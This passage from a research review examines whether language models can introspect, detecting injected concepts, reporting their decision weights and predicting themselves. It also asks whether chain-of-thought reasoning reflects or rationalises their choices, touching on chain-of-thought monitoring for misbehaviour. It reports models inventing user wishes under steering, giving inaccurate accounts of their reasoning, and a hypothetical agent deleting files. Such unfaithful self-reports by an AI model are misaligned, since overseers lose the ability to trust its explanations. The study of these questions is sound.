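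Small models don't always pass the first of these checks. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, and concluded that a general shift towards "yes" confounds the test in small models.

Lindsey considers noticing the injection more interesting than naming the concept. He suggests that a model might notice the injection through a simple anomaly detector that responds whenever activations differ from what is expected in that context.

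### Noticing a thought without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the ranges were 4% to 32% and 1% to 13%. Neither model gave a false alarm, though the researchers ran only 30 trials without an injection on Qwen and 50 on Llama.

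Qwen made 4,733 wrong guesses, and 74.8% of them were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. The models guessed common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If they had partial access to the injected concept, their mistakes should often be near misses, such as "river" for "ocean". Qwen also gives "apple" a probability of 97% when told only to "Name a word".

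Lederman and Mahowald then tried to change naming and detection separately. In Lindsey's set-up, the model's turn before the question is just "Ok." They replaced this with the concept itself, for example "Bread." At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6% to 24%, while detection did not rise by more than 11 percentage points at any layer. When they stopped steering before the answer began, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often at the middle and later layers.

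The timing of Qwen's guesses supported the same conclusion. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, and correct ones came later, after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects a disturbance early and works out a name for it afterwards. Continued steering sometimes supplies the right name, and otherwise the model uses a default. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may notice a real reaction in themselves and then make up what it was about.

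Some of Qwen's "yes" answers were plainly not detections of anything, so even its detection rate overstates what it detected. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At one of the better layers, an injected Qwen claimed in 29% of answers that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so these false claims don't account for the whole effect.

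### When only the prompt is odd

In Lindsey's test, something is unusual only in the trials with an injection, so a model that can tell only that something is strange will score as well as one that can tell that someone has altered its activations. To separate these two abilities, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and put strange text in the prompt, repeating that the model was obsessed with some concept, such as sushi, and had to bring it into every conversation.

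When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", four open models often answered "injection" on these trials. Gemma 3 27B did so in 48.5% of them, compared with 10.9% of the trials with a real injection. The researchers then offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. The table gives Llama-3.1-70B's answers to one version of this question.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
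|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Added the strange prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Llama detected most of the injections, but then its choice between the two causes was close to chance. Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

This is good evidence that a "yes" in the original test doesn't show that a model recognizes an injection as an injection, but weaker evidence about what else the model knows. The strange text was visible to the model, so it could have answered correctly just by reading, yet Llama said more than half the time that nothing had happened. A model that fails at this may simply be bad at the task. The layer where the researchers injected the concept may matter too. In their main results, the setting that worked best for Llama was layer 2 of 80, where the activations still mostly reflect the words in the prompt,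 so an injection there is a lot like a change to the prompt. But they also tried deeper layers, which worked no better.

A model could also know what it is thinking about without knowing where the thought came from, like a person with a tune in their head who can't say whether they heard it on the radio. Singh and colleagues accept that this is possible.

Their other experiments examine tests in which a model predicts labels that researchers have computed from its activations. In one test, devised by Ji-An and colleagues, the model sees sentences with these labels and then has to label new ones. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier trained only on the unprocessed input did at least as well as the model. When they based the labels on an arbitrary pattern unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always given the more common label.

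In another test, models predicted whether their own knowledge or a false statement in the prompt would dominate their processing. A classifier that saw only two names from each example, such as "France" and "Rome", chose the right one of three labels 50% of the time, against 46% for Llama 3 70B, and 57% of the time, against 48% for Gemma 3 27B. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's observers matched the readers' explanations without seeing the file. The models could therefore have done the task without access to their own states, though these results don't prove that they lacked it. The injected-thought test is better on this point because the text is the same with or without an injection.

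### More than a bias towards "yes"

Sampled answers may understate what a model detects. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with the logit lens, a method that applies the model's final decoding step to earlier layers to show how likely each answer is at that point. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in trials where their models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection.

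Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found traces of which concept they had injected. They switched off the steering, showed the model a shuffled list of nine numbered concepts and asked it for the number of the injected one. With the most favourable prompt, guesses read from a late layer were correct 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Overall, the guesses carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9).

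A signal that only indicated that something was wrong couldn't produce this result. But Lederman and Mahowald object that the result shows only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognizes them as the injected thought. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. A lingering trace of "death" might make the number beside "death" seem like the best fit. The model also did about as well when the researchers falsely told it in the prompt that they had retrained its weights, so it apparently couldn't tell what they had done to it.

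In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of how a model detects an injection. They injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B and tested whether it detects some patterns merely because they point in a direction that favours "yes". If so, a pattern that triggers detection should no longer do so when reversed. They took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and steered it from one towards the other, then the opposite way. In 23.3% of pairs, steering in each direction triggered detection, which a single "yes" direction can't explain.

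They then traced the detection through the network. Many features each respond weakly to a particular kind of disturbance. Together, these features suppress a smaller set of "gate" features in later layers, which otherwise push the model to answer "no". When the researchers reset the most important gates to their undisturbed values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depended on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

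This default "no" also explains much of the low false-alarm rate. Before training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 42% of trials without an injection, roughly as often as in trials with one. Another model, OLMo, became able to tell the two kinds of trial apart during training on pairs of better and worse answers. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern behind Gemma's refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Some denials in the original test may therefore reflect how assistants learn to talk about themselves, rather than a failure to register the injection.

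*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* avoids the "yes" problem by asking the model where a concept was injected. The researchers injected it at one of ten words, or at none. Three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right word in 44% to 66% of injection trials on average, where guessing among the ten would give 10%. They scored below 10% when the researchers injected random patterns of the same size, so the strength of the disturbance alone was not enough for them to locate it.

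In these models, one group of attention heads influenced whether the model reported an injection, and one or two later heads helped determine where it reported one. The researchers combined the first group's outputs from an injection at one word with the later heads' outputs from an injection at a second word. The model then named the second word in about 40% of trials and the first in 3% to 5%.

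### An alarm or self-knowledge?

None of this rules out the explanation that models are only detecting anomalies. Macar and colleagues show that detection isn't a crude bias, but they describe the mechanism as a sophisticated anomaly detector. The position experiment shows that such a detector can also locate the disturbance.

If models can detect only that something is unusual, they should often notice an injection without being able to name the concept, make wrong guesses unrelated to it, and react to strange prompts as well as strange activations. They should also have nothing to report about a state that fits its context, since nothing about it would be unusual. If they know the content of their states, their wrong guesses should be close to the truth, and they should be able to report ordinary states as readily as odd ones. Whether they can tell an injection from a prompt is a less decisive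 test, for the same reason as in the example of the tune in someone's head.

The evidence so far suggests that a general signal that something is unusual explains most of what these models say when asked whether they detect a thought. "Apple" is the clearest example. Still, whether the signal occurs depends on the content, even if the model can't report that content. Lindsey had to make random patterns much stronger than concepts before Opus 4.1 detected them, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. Opus 4.1 was also better at detecting abstract concepts, such as "justice" and "betrayal", than other kinds.

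A model can fail to report a state even when that state affects its behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that an injected pain state changed a model's behaviour and remained readable where the answer formed. Yet the model reported the state no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. Researchers could train the model to name the state without error, so the information was usable. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to name injected concepts not used in its training. Models may already have the means to report such states but not usually use them, although training could also have created a new mechanism.

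Researchers disagree about whether detecting only that something is unusual counts as introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* says it does, provided the model's report depends on the internal change and doesn't just put the injected state into words. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents something about its own processing.

### Does the objection reach intentions?

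A general ability to detect that something is unusual does not explain well why Opus 4.1 accepted "bread". If the model apologizes because it detects that the prefilled word is unusual, then injecting a concept into its earlier activations should make it apologize at least as often, since the injection makes the conversation more unusual. But the model apologized less when the injected concept matched the word. Singh and colleagues aimed their critique at the injected-thought test, and it does not apply unchanged to this result.

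However, a simple comparison between the word and the concepts active just before it would explain the result. This comparison is still a kind of anomaly detection, but it measures how odd the word is given the model's own earlier activations. It doesn't require the model to represent having planned anything.

A model that only detects a match should differ from one that knows its intentions when a concept is active but the model has no plan to say it. Lindsey produced this state naturally by telling models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The pattern for that word appeared in their activations as they wrote. When he told them not to think about the word, the pattern was weaker but still above its usual level. In Opus 4.1, the pattern had faded by the final layer, so the model was representing aquariums without being about to mention them.

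A researcher could prefill "aquariums" at that point and ask whether the model had meant to say it. A model that only checks for a match should tend to say yes, while one that knows what it was going to write should say no. None of the studies discussed here reports this test. It would be most informative in the version where the model is told not to think about the word, because the model would then be especially unlikely to have planned to say it.

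A match could mislead the programmer. Suppose the agent considered deleting the settings file and decided to keep it, but someone then planted a delete command in its turn. The file and the idea of deleting it would both have been active beforehand, so the agent might accept the command as its own. This mistake would be most likely when the agent had thought the most about deleting the file.

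## Can a model say what weighed in its decision?

An agent that recognises a delete command as its own may still be wrong about why it issued the command. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

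The researchers found a different method in the model's activations, with two parallel paths, neither of which carried a 1. One path used approximate sizes, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but separately had to develop its own way of adding without writing anything down. Its explanation is therefore what anyone would have guessed from seeing the problem and the result. The tracing method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so something like carrying could have happened in the part it misses, but the two paths are enough to explain the result.

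This was a question about a process, and people are bad at answering those too. The programmer's question about the deleted file is a little different because it is about which considerations counted, such as the file's name, age or similarity to another file, and how much each counted. Researchers can measure this from a model's choices and compare it with what the model reports.

### Comparing stated weights with real ones

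Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave two models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The decision-maker always chose the option with the higher score:

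score = Σ weight(*i*) × value(*i*), summed over the five attributes

If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height was negative, he preferred low ceilings, other things being equal. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, but never showed the models the weights.

They then had the models make 50 new choices for each decision-maker. From these choices they estimated the models' real weights using logistic regression, which estimates how much each attribute shifts the odds of choosing an option. The estimated weights correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences.

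In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without letting them state a choice, so the models couldn't infer their weights from what they had chosen. The stated weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Common sense about what people want in a condo therefore explains very little of the match.

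When Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The researchers scored the reports against the models' choices, so the gain was in accuracy and not just in plausibility.

The training also helped the models report preferences that the researchers had not trained into them. The models made choices for 100 new characters, relying on their own ideas of what a character such as Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. The correlation between stated and real weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. But an outsider with similar ideas about the characters might guess these weights too, so this is weaker evidence that the models have special access to their own preferences.

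The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that it accounts for. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for 56% of the variation in the real weights, and a correlation of 0.5 accounts for 25%. Suppose the real weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100. Someone who ignores the model's report and always guesses zero will typically be off by 58 points. Someone who makes the best use of a report with a correlation of 0.75 will still typically be off by 38. If instead both sets of weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the reported weight will have the wrong sign 23% of the time, showing an attraction as a drawback or the reverse.

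Some of this gap comes from the measurement. Fifty choices give only a rough estimate of five weights, so even a perfect report would not reach a correlation of 1. For people, the highest correlation between stated and real weights that Plunkett and colleagues know of is about 0.80.

The researchers don't claim that the models introspect. A model that learned to choose like Macbeth may also have learned to describe Macbeth's tastes, and may simply retrieve that description when asked. Singh and colleagues make a similar point, though they call the finding the most carefully controlled positive result in the research they review. They add that an outsider who can sample the model's choices could estimate the weights just as the researchers did. The model therefore has privileged access only compared with an outsider who sees a single conversation.

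### The reason for a particular choice

A weight describes how much ceiling height usually counts, but a different factor may have settled a particular decision. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better in at least one respect. Right after each choice, they asked the model which attribute had mattered most.

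For each model and topic, the researchers fitted a formula to a separate set of the model's choices:

log-odds of choosing A = *β*₀ + Σ *β*(*f*) × *d*(*f*)

Here *d*(*f*) is A's advantage over B on attribute *f*, from −2 to 2, and *β*(*f*) is how strongly the model responds to that attribute. Their product is the attribute's contribution to the choice. The researchers took the attribute that contributed most towards the predicted choice as the likely driver.

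Across four model families, the formula predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute the model named was the one that had probably influenced the choice most only 61.0% of the time. This rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano choosing software without extended reasoning to 85% for GPT-5-mini choosing public policies with extended reasoning.

The stated reasons were not arbitrary. Picking one of the four attributes at random would match the one that drove the decision 25% of the time. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models almost never named that attribute as their reason.

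The 61% also slightly understates the models' accuracy. When the formula predicts the wrong choice, its driver is an attribute that favours the option the model rejected, which would be a strange reason for the model to give. If the stated reasons never matched in those cases, they matched in about 76% of the others (0.610 divided by 0.804). Many of the remaining mismatches occurred when the two largest contributions were nearly equal. The stated reason differed from the driver in 42% of the quarter of cases where these contributions were closest, compared with 11% of the quarter where they were furthest apart.

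The formula is only a reconstruction, so Freedman and Toni also tested it directly against the model's stated reasons. In 314 cases where the two disagreed, they removed one attribute from the descriptions of both options. The model's choice changed in 59.2% of these cases when they removed the attribute that drove the choice according to the formula, and in 36.0% when they removed the attribute that the model had named. In these cases, a formula that outsiders had fitted to other choices was a better guide to what mattered than the model's own reason.

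The researchers also asked the same model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was. This copy had not made the choice, but its top-scoring attribute matched the likely driver 61.3% of the time. Having just made the choice apparently gave a model no advantage in explaining it. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson found that people who had not read the applicant's file gave much the same explanations as those who had. The model comparison is weaker evidence, though, because the fresh copy shares all of the model's general tendencies, and a different model might have done worse.

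### Asking what would reverse the decision

Another way to find out what weighed in a decision is to ask what would have reversed it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models label film reviews as positive or negative. Each model then edited the review as little as possible to reverse its own label, and labelled the edited version. If the label flipped, the researchers counted the edit as a faithful explanation. They also tested the models on judging how two sentences were logically related.

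Larger models did much better. Each doubling in size raised the flip rate by about 12 percentage points, and larger models' edits also overlapped more with the words that human annotators had marked as evidence.

When the model was then asked to name the reasons for its label before editing the text, its edits became smaller and more like those a person would make, but they flipped the label less often. A user who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would therefore have preferred the less accurate ones.

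Even when a model's edits to a review flip its own label, this is weak evidence that the model can identify what drives its decisions. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" throughout the review would probably flip the model's label, but it would flip most readers' labels too. The larger models may just be better at writing negative reviews. To show self-knowledge, a model's edits would have to flip its own label more reliably than another model's edits flip it.

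Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that such tests can measure faithfulness in language models at all. A missing comma can change a model's answer, so a label may flip because of odd wording. A model may also keep labelling a review as positive after someone has deleted every word that expressed an opinion. This is a fair warning about any single edit, but it is less of a problem for Freedman and Toni's comparison. They removed both attributes in the same way from the same cases, so odd wording alone is unlikely to explain why one removal mattered so much more.

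Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection, because a model has no access to the process that generates its outputs. Experiments comparing how well models explain themselves and each other have had more mixed results.

### Predicting oneself better than others can

If a model has privileged access to what drives its behaviour, it should predict that behaviour better than another model with the same evidence. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to test this. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about its own hypothetical replies, such as what the second character would be if someone asked it to continue a list of animals. They trained GPT-4o on the same number of facts about Llama's replies.

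On tasks that neither model had seen in training, Llama predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's replies correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was also better at predicting its own replies (49.4%) than Llama was at predicting them (36.6%). With more training, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's replies levelled off at 35.2%, still below Llama's own.

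Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without further training in predicting its own behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. So the predictions depended at least partly on how the model now behaved.

They suggest that the models may simulate themselves, working out what they would reply and then reporting its second character. This would explain why the models failed at questions about long replies, such as whether a film review they wrote would be favourable, since they couldn't compose a whole review internally before answering.

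A model that simulates its choice learns what it would choose, but not why. One of the experiments came closer to testing whether a model knows what weighs in its decision. Llama had to predict whether pressure from a user, such as the question "Are you sure?", would change its answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time, so Llama had no advantage over another model on the question most like the programmer's.

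Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model may predict itself better than other models can simply because none of them is as similar to it. Your twin might likewise guess your order in a restaurant better than a stranger would, without any access to your thoughts. To show privileged access, a model has to predict itself better than a very similar model can.

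Researchers tested 21 open models on grammar, where a model's implicit knowledge can be measured directly. They compared the probabilities each model gave to two nearly identical sentences, only one of which was grammatical, and then asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model introspects, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random starting point.

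They found no such advantage. The more similar two models were, the better one model's answers predicted the other's probabilities, but a model's answers had no detectable extra advantage in predicting its own. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result. The models could handle the questions, since they usually picked the right sentence. But their answers agreed only weakly with their own probabilities, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

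This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models in self-prediction. Before such training, GPT-4o also predicted its own replies poorly, with 32.6% accuracy. Models may need training before they can use any access they have to themselves. But Binder and colleagues didn't compare a model with a nearly identical one, so they can't rule out that the advantage came from similarity. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* also leaves open whether models have privileged access before fine-tuning, and proposes training a different model as the explainer to find out.

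### Privileged access or a shared format?

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison for descriptions of a model's internal states. The researchers took features (patterns in the activations) from Llama-3.1-8B and trained several models to describe them. For example, a good description of a feature that responds to Tokyo, New York and Paris is "city names". They inserted the pattern into the explaining model as if it were a word. If that model's activations were lists of numbers of a different length from Llama-3.1-8B's, they added a learned conversion to make the pattern fit.

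The scores in the table are out of 100. For single features, they measure how closely the description matched a reference description. For whole activations, they measure how well the description predicted where the pattern would be active.

| Model explaining Llama-3.1-8B | Single features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
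| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, conversion learned from scratch | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, conversion trained beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |

Li and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of privileged access, because Llama-3.1-8B explained itself better than a larger, more capable model explained it. They report the same pattern when models predicted how altering the activations or deleting part of the input would change the output.

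Singh and colleagues object that this advantage follows from how the models are built, because a model processes its own activations in its own format, while another model first has to translate them. Two results in the table support the objection. Two closely related models, which presumably use nearly the same format, described single features as well as the model itself did. A better translation also raised the larger Llama's score from 63.9 to 74.1, almost closing the gap. A large gap remained for whole activations, and either imperfect translation or a real advantage could explain it.

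The objection affects what we should call this ability more than whether the descriptions are right. Training clearly made them more accurate. An untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored only 40.1 on single features, even when the researchers kept the best of five attempts. If a shared format fully explains the result, a developer could train a sister model to describe an agent's features just as well. But a model that can describe what a pattern stands for may not be able to say what weighed in a decision.

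### Explanations that keep up with behaviour

Training a model to explain its decisions also changes how it decides. The correct explanations in the training data come from the model's earlier behaviour, so they gradually go out of date, and a model that merely imitated them would end up describing how it used to decide.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, looked at whether this happens. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that included a line such as "Hint: A", and trained it to say how its answer would change without the hint. To get the correct explanations, they ran each question with and without the hint on the model before training. During training, they also penalised the model for drifting from its original answers.

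The model's behaviour still changed somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, 79% of the model's explanations fitted the new behaviour, although none of the examples it was given described that behaviour. The figure was 82% for questions about whether telling a story in the first person would change the model's verdict on the narrator, and 63% for questions about whether a user's stated role would change its willingness to help. Without the penalty for drifting, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

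The researchers then looked inside the model for a link between its answers and its explanations. They swapped activations between pairs of questions and measured how much each swap shifted the answer and the explanation. Swaps that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the explanation draws on much of the same computation as the answer, as a grounded report would. The result also casts doubt on the claim by Herrewijnen and colleagues that models have no access to the process behind their outputs, at least for models trained this way.

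Of the methods discussed here, this one gives the best evidence that a model can accurately explain what influenced its decision. The researchers checked each explanation by removing the hint and seeing what the model did, so an explanation couldn't pass just by sounding convincing. But the question named the possible influence. The model had to say whether the hint mattered and what it would have answered without it, but didn't have to identify the hint as an influence on its own. An agent that deletes files with "old" in their names might answer correctly when someone asks whether the name mattered, but still say it was removing duplicates when someone only asks why it deleted them.

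Self-simulation could also explain the result. The model may work out what it would answer with and without the hint, then report the difference. That is enough to explain an action that follows a stable habit, such as deleting files with "old" in their names. But if the model would usually have kept a file and deleted it this time only by chance, it could describe its usual priorities accurately and still be wrong about why it deleted this one.

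## Is reasoning written before an action more reliable than an explanation given afterwards?

The agent may have written a few paragraphs of reasoning before it deleted the settings file. If the software saved them, the programmer can read them instead of asking the agent why it acted.

This chain of thought has one clear advantage over an explanation written after the deletion. It was already in the text when the agent chose the command, so it could have influenced that choice. If the agent wrote "this is a duplicate, so it can go", that sentence may well have helped to cause the deletion.

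For some tasks, a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer. It passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in a row before it has to produce a token. To do a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so anyone who reads them sees part of the real working. People, too, tend to report their thinking more accurately during a task than afterwards. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers monitor written reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but add that this method misses some misbehaviour and that changes in how developers build models could make it less useful.

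But a text can come before an action without causing it. A manager who has already settled on a candidate can still write out the pros and cons of all the applicants before announcing the choice.

### Predicting the choice before the reasoning starts

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that models do something similar. They gave two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two sets of requests and studied whether the models called a tool, such as a weather lookup. Some requests needed a tool, and for others the model was supposed to answer directly, ask for more information or decline.

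The researchers trained probes on the activations just before the first word of reasoning to predict whether the model would call a tool. They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random case where the model called a tool than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both sets of requests, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations.

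They then used steering to test whether this early signal affects the decision. They took the average difference between the activations that preceded tool calls and those that didn't, and added or subtracted it while the model read the request and wrote its response. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and the direction. Steering with a pattern from an unrelated task reversed no decisions.

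In one case, the user typed "play baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen reasoned that it had no way to play music and told the user so. With steering, it identified the same problem, but then suggested that the user might want the volume function and concluded, "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100."

Two other models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered response with the unsteered one and sorted the differences into categories. The table shows the total number of decisions that both judges agreed were reversed, across both steered models and both sets of requests.

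| Main change in the steered reasoning | Steered into calling a tool | Steered out of calling a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, settings or wishes of the user | 108 | 4 |
| Admitted an obstacle, then dismissed it on weak grounds | 48 | 0 |
| Argued fluently for the new action, with no visible conflict | 1 | 23 |
| Hedged and reconsidered much more | 0 | 29 |
| Wavered between the two actions | 4 | 32 |
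| Total | 161 | 88 |

The difference between the columns is probably due largely to the task. When a model had originally decided against calling a tool, often no suitable tool was available or some information was missing. Almost any argument for a call therefore had to include something made up, whereas an argument against one only had to raise a doubt. For example, when the task was to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, a steered Qwen's reasoning included a doubt about whether the name of the state was also needed, and its response ended with a request for more details. The judges also knew which response the researchers had steered and in which direction, unlike the raters in the face experiments.

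Even so, the model often defended in its reasoning a choice that the researchers had steered it into, much as the split-brain patient defended pointing at the shovel. But the patient gave his reason after he had pointed, while the researchers were still steering the model as it wrote its reasoning. The steering may therefore have changed the action partly by changing the reasoning.

One result suggests that the written reasoning influenced the decision. The strongest steering reversed 26% to 62% of Qwen's decisions when it reasoned first, but only 18% to 29% when it answered without writing any reasoning. If Qwen had already settled on a choice before reasoning, leaving the reasoning out should not have made it harder to steer. The steering may have had more effect because the reasoning gave it more tokens to act on, but then it still worked partly through those tokens.

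### A leaning is not yet a decision

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that models can encode their choice of action before they begin to deliberate. Yet a probe's prediction from before the reasoning agreed with its prediction from the end in only a little over 80% of cases. The later prediction matched the model's action almost perfectly, so in up to a fifth of cases the model did something other than what its early state suggested. Some of these mismatches may be probe errors, but if any were real changes of mind, the choice was not settled beforehand in those cases.

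A probe can also predict a choice that the model hasn't made yet. For example, it may be detecting that none of the tools suits the request, which will later lead the model to decline. Steering wouldn't rule this out, because making the model process the request as if a suitable tool existed would also change what it does. It would be useful to check how well a classifier could predict the choice from the text of the request alone.

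Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found a similar early signal. They gave five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families four kinds of yes-or-no question, and used probes to try to predict each answer from the activations just after the words "Let's think step by step". They suspect that the probes detect general concepts, such as "implausible", rather than anything like "my answer is A". The table compares the results with how much the reasoning improved the models' accuracy, averaged over the five models.

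| Question | Gain in accuracy from reasoning | AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 1.2 points | 0.99–1.00 |
| Is this behaviour acceptable? | −0.2 points | 0.99–1.00 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 9.4 points | 0.81–0.96 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 9.7 points | 0.69–0.88 |

On the first two tasks, the answers were almost perfectly predictable and the reasoning barely changed accuracy. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, the answers were hardest to predict. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out these answers while they write.

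This is plausible, but a weak early signal can also mean that a model is guessing. Gemma 2 2B had the least predictable answers on logical deduction, yet reasoning didn't improve its accuracy. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning and had the most predictable answers of the five. If an answer is partly luck, no probe can predict it well, whether or not the model needed to reason.

Cox and colleagues also tampered with the reasoning. When they replaced it with three dots, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with a lightly edited version that implied the wrong answer, the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers about anachronisms. So the models could spot an anachronism without written reasoning but usually followed reasoning that pointed the other way, which suggests that their early leaning was more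 like a first impression than a decision.

Steering produced bad arguments here too. One model originally answered, correctly, that it was implausible for the footballer Lionel Messi to shoot a free throw. After steering, it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and gave the opposite answer. Another model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called that same statement implausible. In a sample of 200 wrong answers that steering had produced, an AI judge found a false premise in 155 and a conclusion that didn't follow in 148. A careful reader could have caught many of these errors. The steering continued through the final answer, so it may sometimes have changed the answer directly rather than through the reasoning.

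None of the five models was trained specifically to reason. Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, and found that the early signal was much weaker on every task except anachronisms. They also found that steering changed hardly any more answers than a random push of the same size. They suggest that reasoning models decide more of their answers while writing out their reasoning. But Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict the same model's tool choices before it began to reason. A model may therefore lean strongly towards calling a tool from the start, yet still need to reason to solve a logic puzzle.

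### When the answer stops changing

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, tracked the model's answer without a probe by cutting its reasoning off after each sentence and making it answer at once. Across four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

These averages combine tasks with very different results. If we ignore changes that soon reversed, Qwen3-4B kept its initial answer 99% of the time when choosing one of several tools. It did so 67% of the time on multiple-choice questions, 63% when writing a search query and 24% on mathematics problems with numerical answers.

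An agent may therefore settle on a tool before it reasons, but work out how to use it as it writes. The programmer's agent could lean towards the delete command as soon as it reads the request to tidy the folder, then use its reasoning to work out which files to delete. Its reasoning might then accurately explain why it deleted the settings file, but would be a poor guide to why it deleted anything at all.

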